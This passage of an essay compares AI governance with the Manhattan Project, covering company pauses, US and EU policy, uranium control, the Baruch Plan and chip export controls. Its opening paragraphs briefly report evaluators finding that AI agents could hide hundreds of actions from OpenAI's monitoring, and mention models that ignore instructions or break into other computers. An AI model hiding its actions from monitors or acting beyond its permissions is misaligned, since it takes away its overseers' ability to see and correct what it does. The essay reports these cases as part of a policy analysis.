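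By late October the two companies had gone no further in public. OpenAI was training again, and Anthropic's prospectus, as Mowshowitz read it, ruled out the company slowing down unilaterally. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. The evaluators may still prove important, because without their access outsiders would have had to take OpenAI's word for both the safety of its systems and the pauses.

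In these episodes, OpenAI gave up training time and a planned release, which shows that some restraint is possible under competition. But both pauses were shorter than a month, and in every case the danger came from a system that OpenAI could not control. A company has strong commercial reasons not to sell a model that ignores its instructions or let one break into other people's computers. It would have much weaker reasons to stop work on a model that obeyed its customers perfectly and helped some of them do harm.

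### What governments have done

The United States has relied mostly on companies' promises. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed at the White House to let outsiders test their models. That October, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but could not have ended the government's 1946 monopoly on atomic energy that way, because it was established by an Act of Congress.

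Some officials wanted a much larger role for the state. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave as its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* notes that it is not entirely clear what such a programme would involve, but suggests that the government would start it, that it would consolidate private resources such as compute, and that investment in compute would reach a share of GDP similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme at its peak.

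Private companies have already reached the Manhattan Project's share of GDP without the other two features. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, has mainly the first. It directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI-assisted research. The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. But companies take part by agreement and keep their own chips and models, and any new money would have to come from Congress. The mission is structured much more like a research partnership than like Groves's command.

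On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026), but no court can enforce it. On the same day he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Official American documents now use the term for a much wider class of systems than most of the literature does, where it means AI far beyond human ability.

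Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to press reports summarised in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models and the consequences of too much regulation. It will also consider whether laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. At present, the public learns of most incidents when a company chooses to disclose them.

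The task force's reported members include the vice-president, the secretary of defense and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. None of the members the newspaper names is a working AI researcher, just as Roosevelt's policy group of 1941 had no nuclear physicist. Democrats in Congress objected that a task force is no substitute for enforceable safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorized by Congress.

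The Justice Department announced a task force of its own on 5 November. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and recommend enforcement priorities. Its founding memorandum is mainly about protecting American technology from misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudulent companies. The memorandum also includes a request for advice on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The task force is a firmer instrument than the accord because prosecutors can act under existing law, but they usually act after somebody has done harm.

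The European Union has the strongest legal powers over the companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have a model withdrawn from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. That is small next to $800 billion of commitments, and losing European customers would probably do more harm. The Commission cannot direct the research that American laboratories do in the United States.

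Illinois law requires audits of AI developers, which the White House accord leaves voluntary. A single state can impose this requirement on companies that do business there, and large companies may find it easiest to follow one procedure everywhere. But a single state cannot control how fast the industry moves.

### The debate on a government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve rapidly to superintelligence, giving whoever had them first a decisive military advantage. He thought that companies could not protect their model weights from Chinese intelligence, and that the head of a start-up should not command something so powerful. He expected officials to step in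 once they understood this, probably late and in a hurry.

He thought the companies might work for the government under contract, as aircraft makers do for the Air Force, and did not expect it to seize them. His case was partly a prediction and partly a recommendation. He wanted a proper chain of command and military-grade security, and he thought that a country with a safe lead could use some of it to make its systems safe. In the inequality above, a single project would increase $L$ by ending the competition between American laboratories and making theft harder.

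The prediction has until 2028 to come true, and in late 2026 the evidence was mixed. The president had taken a personal interest in AI and put the head of American intelligence in charge of policy. But he had asked the companies to audit themselves and repeatedly said he did not want to hold them back. The nuclear record counts against Aschenbrenner's confidence in government security. The Army controlled everyone at Los Alamos, and Klaus Fuchs still gave the implosion design to the Soviet Union. A copy of a model's weights would be more useful to a spy than Fuchs's notes were, because the Soviet Union had to build factories before it could use the design.

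*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, rejects the plan because a project aimed at lasting dominance would succeed only if China stood by. China could steal the results, sabotage the work or, in an extreme case, attack the data centres. Groves could hide his factories in remote valleys because nobody was watching from above, but satellites can now detect a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

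This objection is strong against a race and weaker against government ownership. If Chinese leaders feared an American superintelligence, they would have about as much reason to sabotage OpenAI as to sabotage a federal laboratory. A government project might alarm them more by making the military purpose explicit. But it might also make a deal easier, since they could negotiate with a single party.

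*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, makes a related argument that if superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, as people who want the United States to race assume, then a race would be extremely dangerous even for the winner. A rival might go to war to prevent defeat, a hurried developer might lose control of the system, and a government that did control it might no longer need to answer to its citizens. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and its rival face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer mutual restraint to victory but races because it doubts that the other will hold back.

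A small example with made-up payoffs makes the logic clear. Each number is what one country gets.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

If a country thinks that its rival will hold back with probability $q$, holding back is worth $4q$ and racing is worth $3q + (1 - q)$. Holding back is the better choice when

$$4q > 2q + 1, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad q > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

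Inspections or other evidence that raised $q$ above one half would be enough to stop the race. If winning alone is worth 5, however, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth $4q + 1$, which is always more than the $4q$ from not racing, so a country races however much it trusts the other.

Which of the two games the countries are playing depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control. If winning is worth 6 with control and nothing without it, and the winner loses control with probability $r$, then winning is worth $6(1 - r)$ on average. That is less than the 4 from mutual restraint only if $r$ is above one third. *The Manhattan Trap* is convincing for leaders who think the risk is that high. Leaders who put it at 5% would see a prisoner's dilemma and race, and experts disagree too much for anyone to prove them wrong. The Soviet leaders of 1945 would not have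 been persuaded either, because they expected to control their own bomb and feared only the American one.

The same reasoning fits the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic's position was that it would slow down with the whole industry but not alone. A company in a trust dilemma would be expected to say this, but it would also be convenient for a company that had no intention of slowing down. The two cases are hard to tell apart until somebody offers an agreement that others can verify.

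### One owner and several

A government project would put American AI under a single owner and a president who could stop the work, as the bomb was from 1942. In 2026 nobody can halt the whole field. The founders of Anthropic could end their company's work, but OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI would carry on. Investors can withhold money from any of these companies, but they care chiefly about returns. The European Commission can take a model off the market in Europe, and Illinois can require an audit.

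Researchers, however, have more freedom when the field has several owners. Szilard had no rival project to join when he quarrelled with Groves. A researcher who thinks an AI laboratory has become reckless can resign, say so in public, and join a competitor. The Atomic Energy Act suggests how a president in sole command of the field could take away all three options.

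## Uranium as a bottleneck, 1940 to 1949

A government that wanted an atomic bomb in the 1940s had to find uranium ore, and then either enrich the uranium or use it in a reactor to make plutonium. Geologists knew of only a few deposits of rich ore, and enrichment capacity was scarce because the plants cost so much to build. A reactor running on natural uranium also needed a moderator, such as graphite or heavy water. Graphite was common but rarely pure enough, and heavy water makes up only about one part in 7,000 of ordinary water. Groves reported in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that three American plants and a Canadian one were making heavy water in case graphite failed.

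Countries ran short of different things. When the German army overran Belgium in May 1940, it captured about 3,200 tonnes of uranium compounds at a refinery in Olen. This was far more than Germany ever used, but it lacked enrichment plants and a good moderator. Ord thinks most of the powers could get uranium fairly easily, but that a lack of it seriously held back Japan and the Soviet Union.

Governments that wanted to control the bomb were interested in uranium ore because every route to a bomb began with it, much as all AI developers now depend on advanced chips. Anyone who held all the ore could stop a rival without knowing whether the rival planned to use uranium-235 or plutonium.

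### The drums on Staten Island

The richest known uranium ore came from Shinkolobwe, a mine in the Belgian Congo that belonged to the Belgian company Union Minière. Its best ore was 65% uranium oxide, at a time when most mine operators considered 0.03% good. The company had mined the ore mainly for radium, and closed the mine in 1937 because it already had enough uranium to supply the small market for about thirty years. The main buyers were makers of coloured ceramics.

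In 1939 British scientists warned Edgar Sengier, the director of Union Minière, about what might happen if Germany got its uranium ore. In 1940 he shipped about 1,200 tons, half of the mine's stock, to a warehouse on Staten Island in New York. The National Park Service's *Staten Island, New York* says he also wanted to protect the company's assets and perhaps find a higher bidder. The drums, labelled as uranium ore, stood there for two years. Sengier offered the uranium to the State Department, but its officials were looking for cobalt, and nobody told the department about the bomb project until February 1945.

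The Army found out about the drums in September 1942, after Sengier applied for a licence to ship some of the ore to Canada. Kenneth Nichols, Groves's deputy, went to Sengier's office and left with an eight-sentence agreement written on a yellow pad. Under it, the United States would buy the Staten Island ore and have first claim on another 3,000 tons in the Congo. According to Atomic Archive, planners had expected to need only 150 tons through mid-1944. The Army soon set a target about ten times as high.

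Canada's ore came from the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake, near the Arctic Circle, which boats could reach only from July to early October. The Canadian government secretly bought shares in the mining company and made it a state corporation in January 1944. In Colorado, the Army reprocessed waste from earlier mining, and by late 1944 it had about 800 tons of uranium oxide from the state, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Grand Junction, CO*. By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 9,100 tonnes of oxide, of which 68% came from the Congo, 13% from Colorado and 11% from Canada. The rest included uranium captured in Europe.

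### From ore to bombs

The Hiroshima bomb contained 64 kilograms of uranium, of which about 80%, or 51 kilograms, was uranium-235. A tonne of natural uranium contains about 7.1 kilograms of uranium-235. If an enrichment plant recovers a share $f$ of it, the natural uranium needed for one bomb is

$$M = \frac{51}{7.1 \, f} \approx \frac{7.2}{f} \text{ tonnes}$$

A perfect plant would therefore need 7.2 tonnes. Ord gives about 10 tonnes per bomb, which implies that the plants recovered 72% of the uranium-235. The physicist and historian Cameron Reed gives 8.3 tonnes, which implies 87%. The two estimates are close enough to show that Ord's is about right, although both may slightly overstate how much uranium-235 the wartime plants recovered, because engineers had only just got them working.

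Uranium makes up about 85% of the oxide by weight, so a tonne of Shinkolobwe's best ore held about 0.55 tonnes of uranium. Ten tonnes of uranium then required

$$\frac{10}{0.65 \times 0.85} \approx 18 \text{ tonnes of ore}$$

From ore with 0.03% oxide, the same calculation gives about 39,000 tonnes.

The ore itself was cheap. The US government paid about $9.1 million, or about $340 per tonne, for some 27,000 tonnes of African ore. This ore averaged about 13% uranium oxide and yielded some 3,500 tonnes of it, so the ore for one uranium bomb cost around $31,000. At the same price per tonne, the 39,000 tonnes of ore needed for one bomb at 0.03% oxide would have cost about $13 million. No ceramics maker would pay that, but it is less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Manhattan Project. Poor ore could therefore deter a company much more easily than a government determined to have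 the bomb.

Plutonium required more uranium at the start. Reed estimates that the reactors had to irradiate about 24 tonnes of uranium for each plutonium bomb, while Ord says the American plutonium programme used about 500 tonnes and produced several bombs. These figures are compatible because a reactor will not run until it holds a large load of uranium. A shortage of ore therefore hurts a country most before it has made any plutonium.

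The National Park Service suggests that the United States arguably could not have built its wartime bombs without the Congo's ore. The quantities make this doubtful, since Colorado's 800 tons of oxide contained more than 600 tonnes of uranium. That was about enough for the plutonium programme and several uranium bombs, not counting the material inside the enrichment plants at any one time. The claim is stronger on timing, because Sengier's ore was already in New York in 1942, while much of the Colorado oxide came too late for the first reactors. The United States also relied on the Congo partly by choice, since Groves wanted to conserve North American deposits.

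### The Combined Development Trust

Groves wanted more ore than his own plants needed. In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill set up the Combined Development Trust, a joint agency that bought uranium and thorium outside their own territories. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, which is also fissionable. Groves chaired the Trust, whose other members included a geologist, a former governor of the New York Federal Reserve Bank and a former director of the Bank of England. It began with $25 million, half from each government, and kept its money in an account that the usual auditors did not examine.

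The most important deal was with Belgium. In September its foreign minister, Spaak (1944), sent the American ambassador an agreement to supply 3.44 million pounds of uranium oxide, or about 1,560 tonnes. The Allies would help reopen the flooded mine, and would have first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterwards. Belgium could keep some ore for research and industry, but could not use it for energy without American and British consent. The parties justified these terms as "for the protection of civilization", but Belgium also agreed to do its best to supply whatever ore the two governments needed for military and strategic purposes. The Trust was therefore obtaining uranium for its owners' weapons as well as keeping it from others.

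According to the Nuclear Museum, Brazil and the Netherlands agreed in 1945 to keep their uranium and thorium from the Soviet Union. In December Groves told the Combined Policy Committee, the American, British and Canadian body above the Trust, that he aimed to "secure exclusive control of all deposits". He hoped to exhaust the Congo's deposits within ten years. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* record that the members approved this policy. Robert Patterson, the secretary of war, saw no alternative until there was a wider arrangement and adequate assurance from other powers.

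According to Ord, Britain and the United States controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade uranium ore by the end of the war. Groves (1945) gave a more detailed estimate in a secret letter on 3 December.

| Uranium | Held by the Trust's countries | Held by others |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large lower-grade deposits, workable soon | 60% (South Africa) | 40% (Sweden) |
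| Large low-grade deposits, if cost is no object | 35% (United States and India) | 65% (Soviet Union and Argentina) |

The historian Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Trust monopolised 97% of the world's known uranium. Groves claimed much less, because his 97% covered only current output. He also told the committee that complete control of the world's uranium and thorium was impossible.

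Groves assumed that a country needed a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium for an atomic project. To stop a rival completely, the Trust would have had to keep the rival's stock below this amount, which was tiny compared with what was in the ground. Groves thought the Soviet Union's ore was far inferior to the Trust's and that the Soviets probably could not develop it "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

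### How the Soviet Union found its uranium

The first Soviet supplies came from Germany. As the war ended, both sides hurried to take German uranium, and Soviet teams also removed equipment, material and staff from the Auer company, which had refined uranium near Berlin. According to Ord, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, later estimated that the captured uranium brought forward the start of his first plutonium reactor by about a year. If Kurchatov was right, the shortage of uranium was holding up the reactor, and the Trust's policy was working until the Red Army reached the German stocks.

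The Soviet Union then opened mines in Saxony, in its zone of occupied Germany, and sent prospectors across Central Asia. Uranium had few uses before the war, so nobody had looked very hard for it. Once governments searched, they found it was fairly plentiful. Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010), drawing on a book by Gordin, puts 40% of the world's known uranium reserves inside the Soviet Union. In December 1945 Groves had told the Combined Policy Committee that there was no evidence of high-grade ore there. Both statements may be true if most of the Soviet ore was low-grade, though even low-grade ore was enough to make a bomb.

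Over three months in 1945, Groves raised his estimate of how long the Soviet Union would need to build its first bomb. Gordin collects his forecasts and most of the others below. The American intelligence estimate of October 1946 comes from a CIA history.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | First Soviet bomb expected |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | 1952–1955, at a peacetime pace |
| Groves | October 1945 | 1950–1965 |
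| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 |
| American intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–1953 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of these forecasts had predicted. People with more access to American secrets tended to predict a later date, and Gordin attributes this partly to secrecy. Groves knew about the ore monopoly and the huge industrial effort behind the American bomb, while most of the physicists and journalists making forecasts did not know how much ore the Trust held.

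Groves had also consulted the companies that built his plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, recounts that a DuPont official told Groves the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford. The vice-president of Union Carbide estimated that they would need at least ten years to build a gaseous diffusion plant. But DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, said in June 1945 that they would need "at least four or five years" to build a plant like Hanford if they already had the basic plans. The Soviet Union, which had a great deal of stolen information, tested a bomb a little over four years later. Groves had continued to believe the longer estimates, and in 1948 he told magazine readers that the Soviets would need at least a decade even with complete American blueprints.

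Houghton thinks Groves wrongly assumed that the Soviet Union would do everything as the Americans had done it. Gordin argues instead that Groves correctly identified the obstacles, including the uranium shortage, but did not account for Stalin, who could impose almost any hardship on his population. Groves's letter supports Gordin's explanation, because it shows that Groves had considered whether a government might ignore costs and had thought it unlikely.

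Nobody can say exactly how long the Trust delayed the Soviet project. Gordin says the shortage of ore significantly hampered it, and Kurchatov's estimate suggests a delay of months or a year or two. But the officials relying on the monopoly expected a much longer delay, so they may have felt less urgency about reaching an agreement while they still had the advantage.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

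Control of materials nevertheless became the basis of later nuclear governance. A country could copy stolen designs, but it still had to obtain uranium. In early 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants how an international agreement might use this fact. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas.

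The consultants concluded that a treaty banning bombs, verified by inspectors, would not be enough. A reactor for generating electricity and one for making plutonium do much the same thing, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. Governments that owned such plants could switch them to making bombs at short notice, and each would suspect the others of planning to do so.

They therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines and run the plants that produced fissile material, while nations kept the less dangerous work. The scheme depended on controlling uranium, because thorium cannot start a chain reaction without it. Once the authority owned every legal mine, finding a national mine would be enough to prove a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The authority would also do research because of a concern, related by Los Alamos National Laboratory,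 that people without enough knowledge of the field would not recognise new threats. It would spread its plants among several countries, so that no government could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its own soil and the others would have time to react.

This plan dealt with low-grade ore better than the Trust could, because the Trust could not buy ore in Soviet territory. Inspectors with a right to travel could have policed poor ore more easily than rich ore, since a state that has to dig up 39,000 tonnes of rock for one bomb needs a large and conspicuous mine. But the plan could work only if the Soviet Union let the inspectors in.

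### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and demanded that no permanent member of the Security Council be able to veto it. The Los Alamos account describes the original report as relying more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Under Baruch's version, the United States would keep its bombs until the control system was operating, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, talks continued until the Soviet test in 1949, and the United Nations dissolved its atomic energy commission in 1952.

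Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) examine the years from 1944 to 1951 in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. According to Hatz, they treat the early part of this period as a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. They attribute the failure of these discussions to several causes, whereas Boudreaux and colleagues stress that the terms looked unfair to the Soviet Union.

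The history of uranium supply gives some support to Boudreaux. One of the international authority's first tasks would have been to survey the world's deposits, and ore was what the Soviet programme most lacked. Stalin would have had to reveal where his mines were, and then give them up, to a body proposed by a country that already had bombs and was secretly buying all the uranium it could. The United States would have lost little at that stage. A plan that began with the United States giving up its bombs might have seemed fairer to the Soviets, but the Senate was unlikely to accept it, and Stalin might well have refused inspectors anyway.

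Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. As Hatz summarises their argument, the treaty became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from keeping the weapons away from everyone else. Neither had to give up its own weapons first, so the treaty required much less of them than Baruch had asked of Stalin.

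### Accounting for material by weight

The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, had much weaker powers than the authority Acheson's consultants had imagined. An early draft of its functions, in an archive kept by ICAAD, still gave it a role in distributing uranium. Members with stocks would supply reasonable amounts, and the agency would arrange and verify shipments to projects it had approved. In practice, it mainly inspected material that belonged to others.

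The operator of a nuclear plant keeps accounts much as a warehouse does. For a given period, let $B$ be the amount of material at the beginning, $I$ what comes in, $O$ what goes out and $E$ what the operator measures at the end. The material unaccounted for is

$$\text{MUF} = (B + I - O) - E$$

Inspectors compare the operator's records with the reports its government has sent to the agency. They count the containers and weigh some of them. They also send samples to a laboratory, because weight alone does not show how much of a powder is uranium, or how much of the uranium is uranium-235. Seals and cameras help them check that nobody has opened or moved a container between visits.

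The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. These thresholds work well for a small store but less well for a large factory. If a plant handles 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 0.5%, the uncertainty is 25 kilograms, enough for about three bombs.

Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched. Before that, governments mostly report certain shipments. The agency therefore concentrates on the later stages, where there is less material and each kilogram matters more, rather than trying to control the world's ore as Groves did. But it can account only for material it knows about. In the 1980s, Iraq worked secretly on enrichment while inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared.

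## Computing power as a bottleneck, 2022 to 2026

Groves bought up uranium ore because every route to a bomb began with it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of advanced chips, so several researchers have proposed that governments control AI through chips, much as they control nuclear weapons through uranium and plutonium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares the two chains of production step by step.

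| Step | Nuclear | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | Uranium ore | Silicon and other materials |
| First process | Mining and milling into yellowcake, a uranium oxide powder | Fabrication of chips |
| Second process | Enrichment | Training |
| Product | Low-enriched or highly enriched uranium | A model below or above some level of capability |

Each process is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders can in principle monitor it. Sastry and colleagues also explain why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs many chips and a lot of electricity. The owner of a chip can keep other people from using it. Operations are easy to count, and a few companies dominate several stages of chip production. This concentration makes chips better suited to control than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting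 countries, controls goods that have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

Sastry and colleagues point out that the analogy is inexact, because training processes data and the chips are only where the processing happens. A chip is therefore more like a centrifuge, and a data centre like an enrichment plant. This makes a difference to anyone keeping accounts. A kilogram of uranium-235 can go into only one bomb, but a chip supplies more compute every second it runs. If $n$ chips each sustain $r$ operations a second for $t$ seconds, together they perform

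$$C = n \, r \, t$$

operations. Stricter European rules for AI models begin at $10^{25}$ operations. With chips that sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second, a developer can reach that level with about 9,600 chips in 30 days, or with about 790 in a year. An inspector who counts the chips learns how much a developer could have trained. To learn how much it did train, the inspector also has to know what the chips were doing.

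### Radiation and copying

Nuclear inspectors rely heavily on radiation to detect and identify uranium and plutonium. Chips emit none, so they are harder for border officials to find. Sastry and colleagues suggest that serial numbers, tamper-proofing, inspections and satellite images could partly substitute for radiation detection. These measures would probably be enough for a large data centre, which can be spotted by its electricity use, but not for a crate of chips.

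The more serious limit that Sastry and colleagues admit is that someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the training run. By contrast, someone who steals a bomb design still needs fissile material, which many states have found harder to get than the design. Plutonium taken from a plant also leaves a gap in the accounts that the IAEA checks, but similar accounts would not reveal the theft of weights, because copying them removes nothing.

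According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. Ordinary training also leaves many copies of the weights on different chips, so a developer that deleted a dangerous model could not prove to a rival that every copy was gone. Control over chips is therefore most useful before a dangerous model exists. Afterwards, a government would have to watch every cluster able to run it.

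### From lithography machines to data centres

A chip factory prints circuits onto silicon with light, in a process called lithography. The wavelength of the light limits how small the circuits can be. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly

$$d = k \, \frac{\lambda}{A}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength, $A$ measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and $k$ depends on the process. The best older machines use light of 193 nanometres with $A = 1.35$, so $\lambda / A$ is 143 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres, usually with $A = 0.33$, which gives 41. For the same $k$, they print features about three and a half times smaller. A factory can get finer features out of an older machine by exposing each layer several times, but this takes longer and ruins more chips. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines.

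The next step is fabrication. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, note that TSMC in Taiwan dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on ASML's machines. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs, and the American company Nvidia dominates design.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked next to the processor. To produce one token for one user with a 70-billion-weight model, the chip has to read all 140 gigabytes of weights. Nvidia's H200 reads 4.8 terabytes a second, so this takes about 29 milliseconds. With slower memory, the processor would spend more of its time waiting for data. A handful of suppliers make this memory, chiefly SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

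The finished chips go into data centres. According to Barnett, relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power, and most AI chips are in the United States. But the number of chips in smaller countries is growing fast. He thinks governments could track new chips much more easily than chips already sold, since nearly all the new ones come from a few factories.

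Forecasts differ on how long this concentration will last. Barnett points out that making advanced chips is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed, and that new manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature. Horowitz and Kahn call the dominance of a few firms temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up and slightly less advanced expertise is already spreading. They may both be right, since China could take a long time to match TSMC and still make many less advanced chips much sooner. As Stalin did with low-grade ore, a government could make do with these chips if it were willing to pay for more of them and for more electricity.

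Horowitz and Kahn also think that AI has no input as easy to withhold as uranium or plutonium, because those depend on scarce minerals. The Soviet programme doesn't fit this argument well, since uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful once governments looked for it. Enriched uranium and plutonium have stayed scarce because they are difficult to produce, and chips are scarce for the same reason. The argument is much stronger for model weights, which anyone can copy.

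### The American export controls

In October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rules defined the chips by performance and also covered chipmaking equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield, who saw the controls as the start of an unofficial non-proliferation system for the most advanced AI chips.

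BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, in part by barring exporters from sending the chips to a third country "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. It did not specify whether this covered a Chinese company renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the ten largest importers of AI chips. Many of the data centres there sold their computing power to China.

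In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and restricted the export of some model weights. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.

President Trump then loosened the controls on China, saying in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200, part of Nvidia's Hopper generation, is two generations behind the company's leading chips of late 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January. Sales could not reduce the supply for American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to customers in the United States. Buyers had to follow screening procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test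 the chips. The government also charged a 25% tariff on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China.

The quantity limit allowed China at most a third of such chips sold in the two markets. This was much milder than the exclusive control of all the world's uranium that Groves had wanted.

The Chinese government then restricted imports of the H200 to encourage companies to use Chinese processors. Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips perform $10^{25}$ operations in about 29 days. The chips in Hong Kong would take about 12 hours if they could all run together at the same efficiency.

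Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping them. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she did not explain why. Her predecessor Jensen Huang, the most vocal advocate of sales to China, had left the week before.

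The same week, the United States acted to restrict rented compute. BIS (2026) said its new rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre in the world that will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s or H200s. At the speed assumed above, 750 chips perform about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations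 in a year, so the rule leaves Chinese customers a useful amount of compute but far less than the largest models need.

Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centres already supplying this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already covered some rental arrangements, but companies that relied on its earlier advice have good reason to object.

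The new rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this removed the export control on model weights. The United States therefore tightened its controls on chips while giving up a legal power over weights, the part of AI that is easiest to copy. It had never used that power, so the immediate effect was small.

Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on the day the rule took effect. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that China's official account of the meeting did not mention chips. In an interview that week, Trump suggested that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after Hopper, in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

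### Effects on Chinese developers

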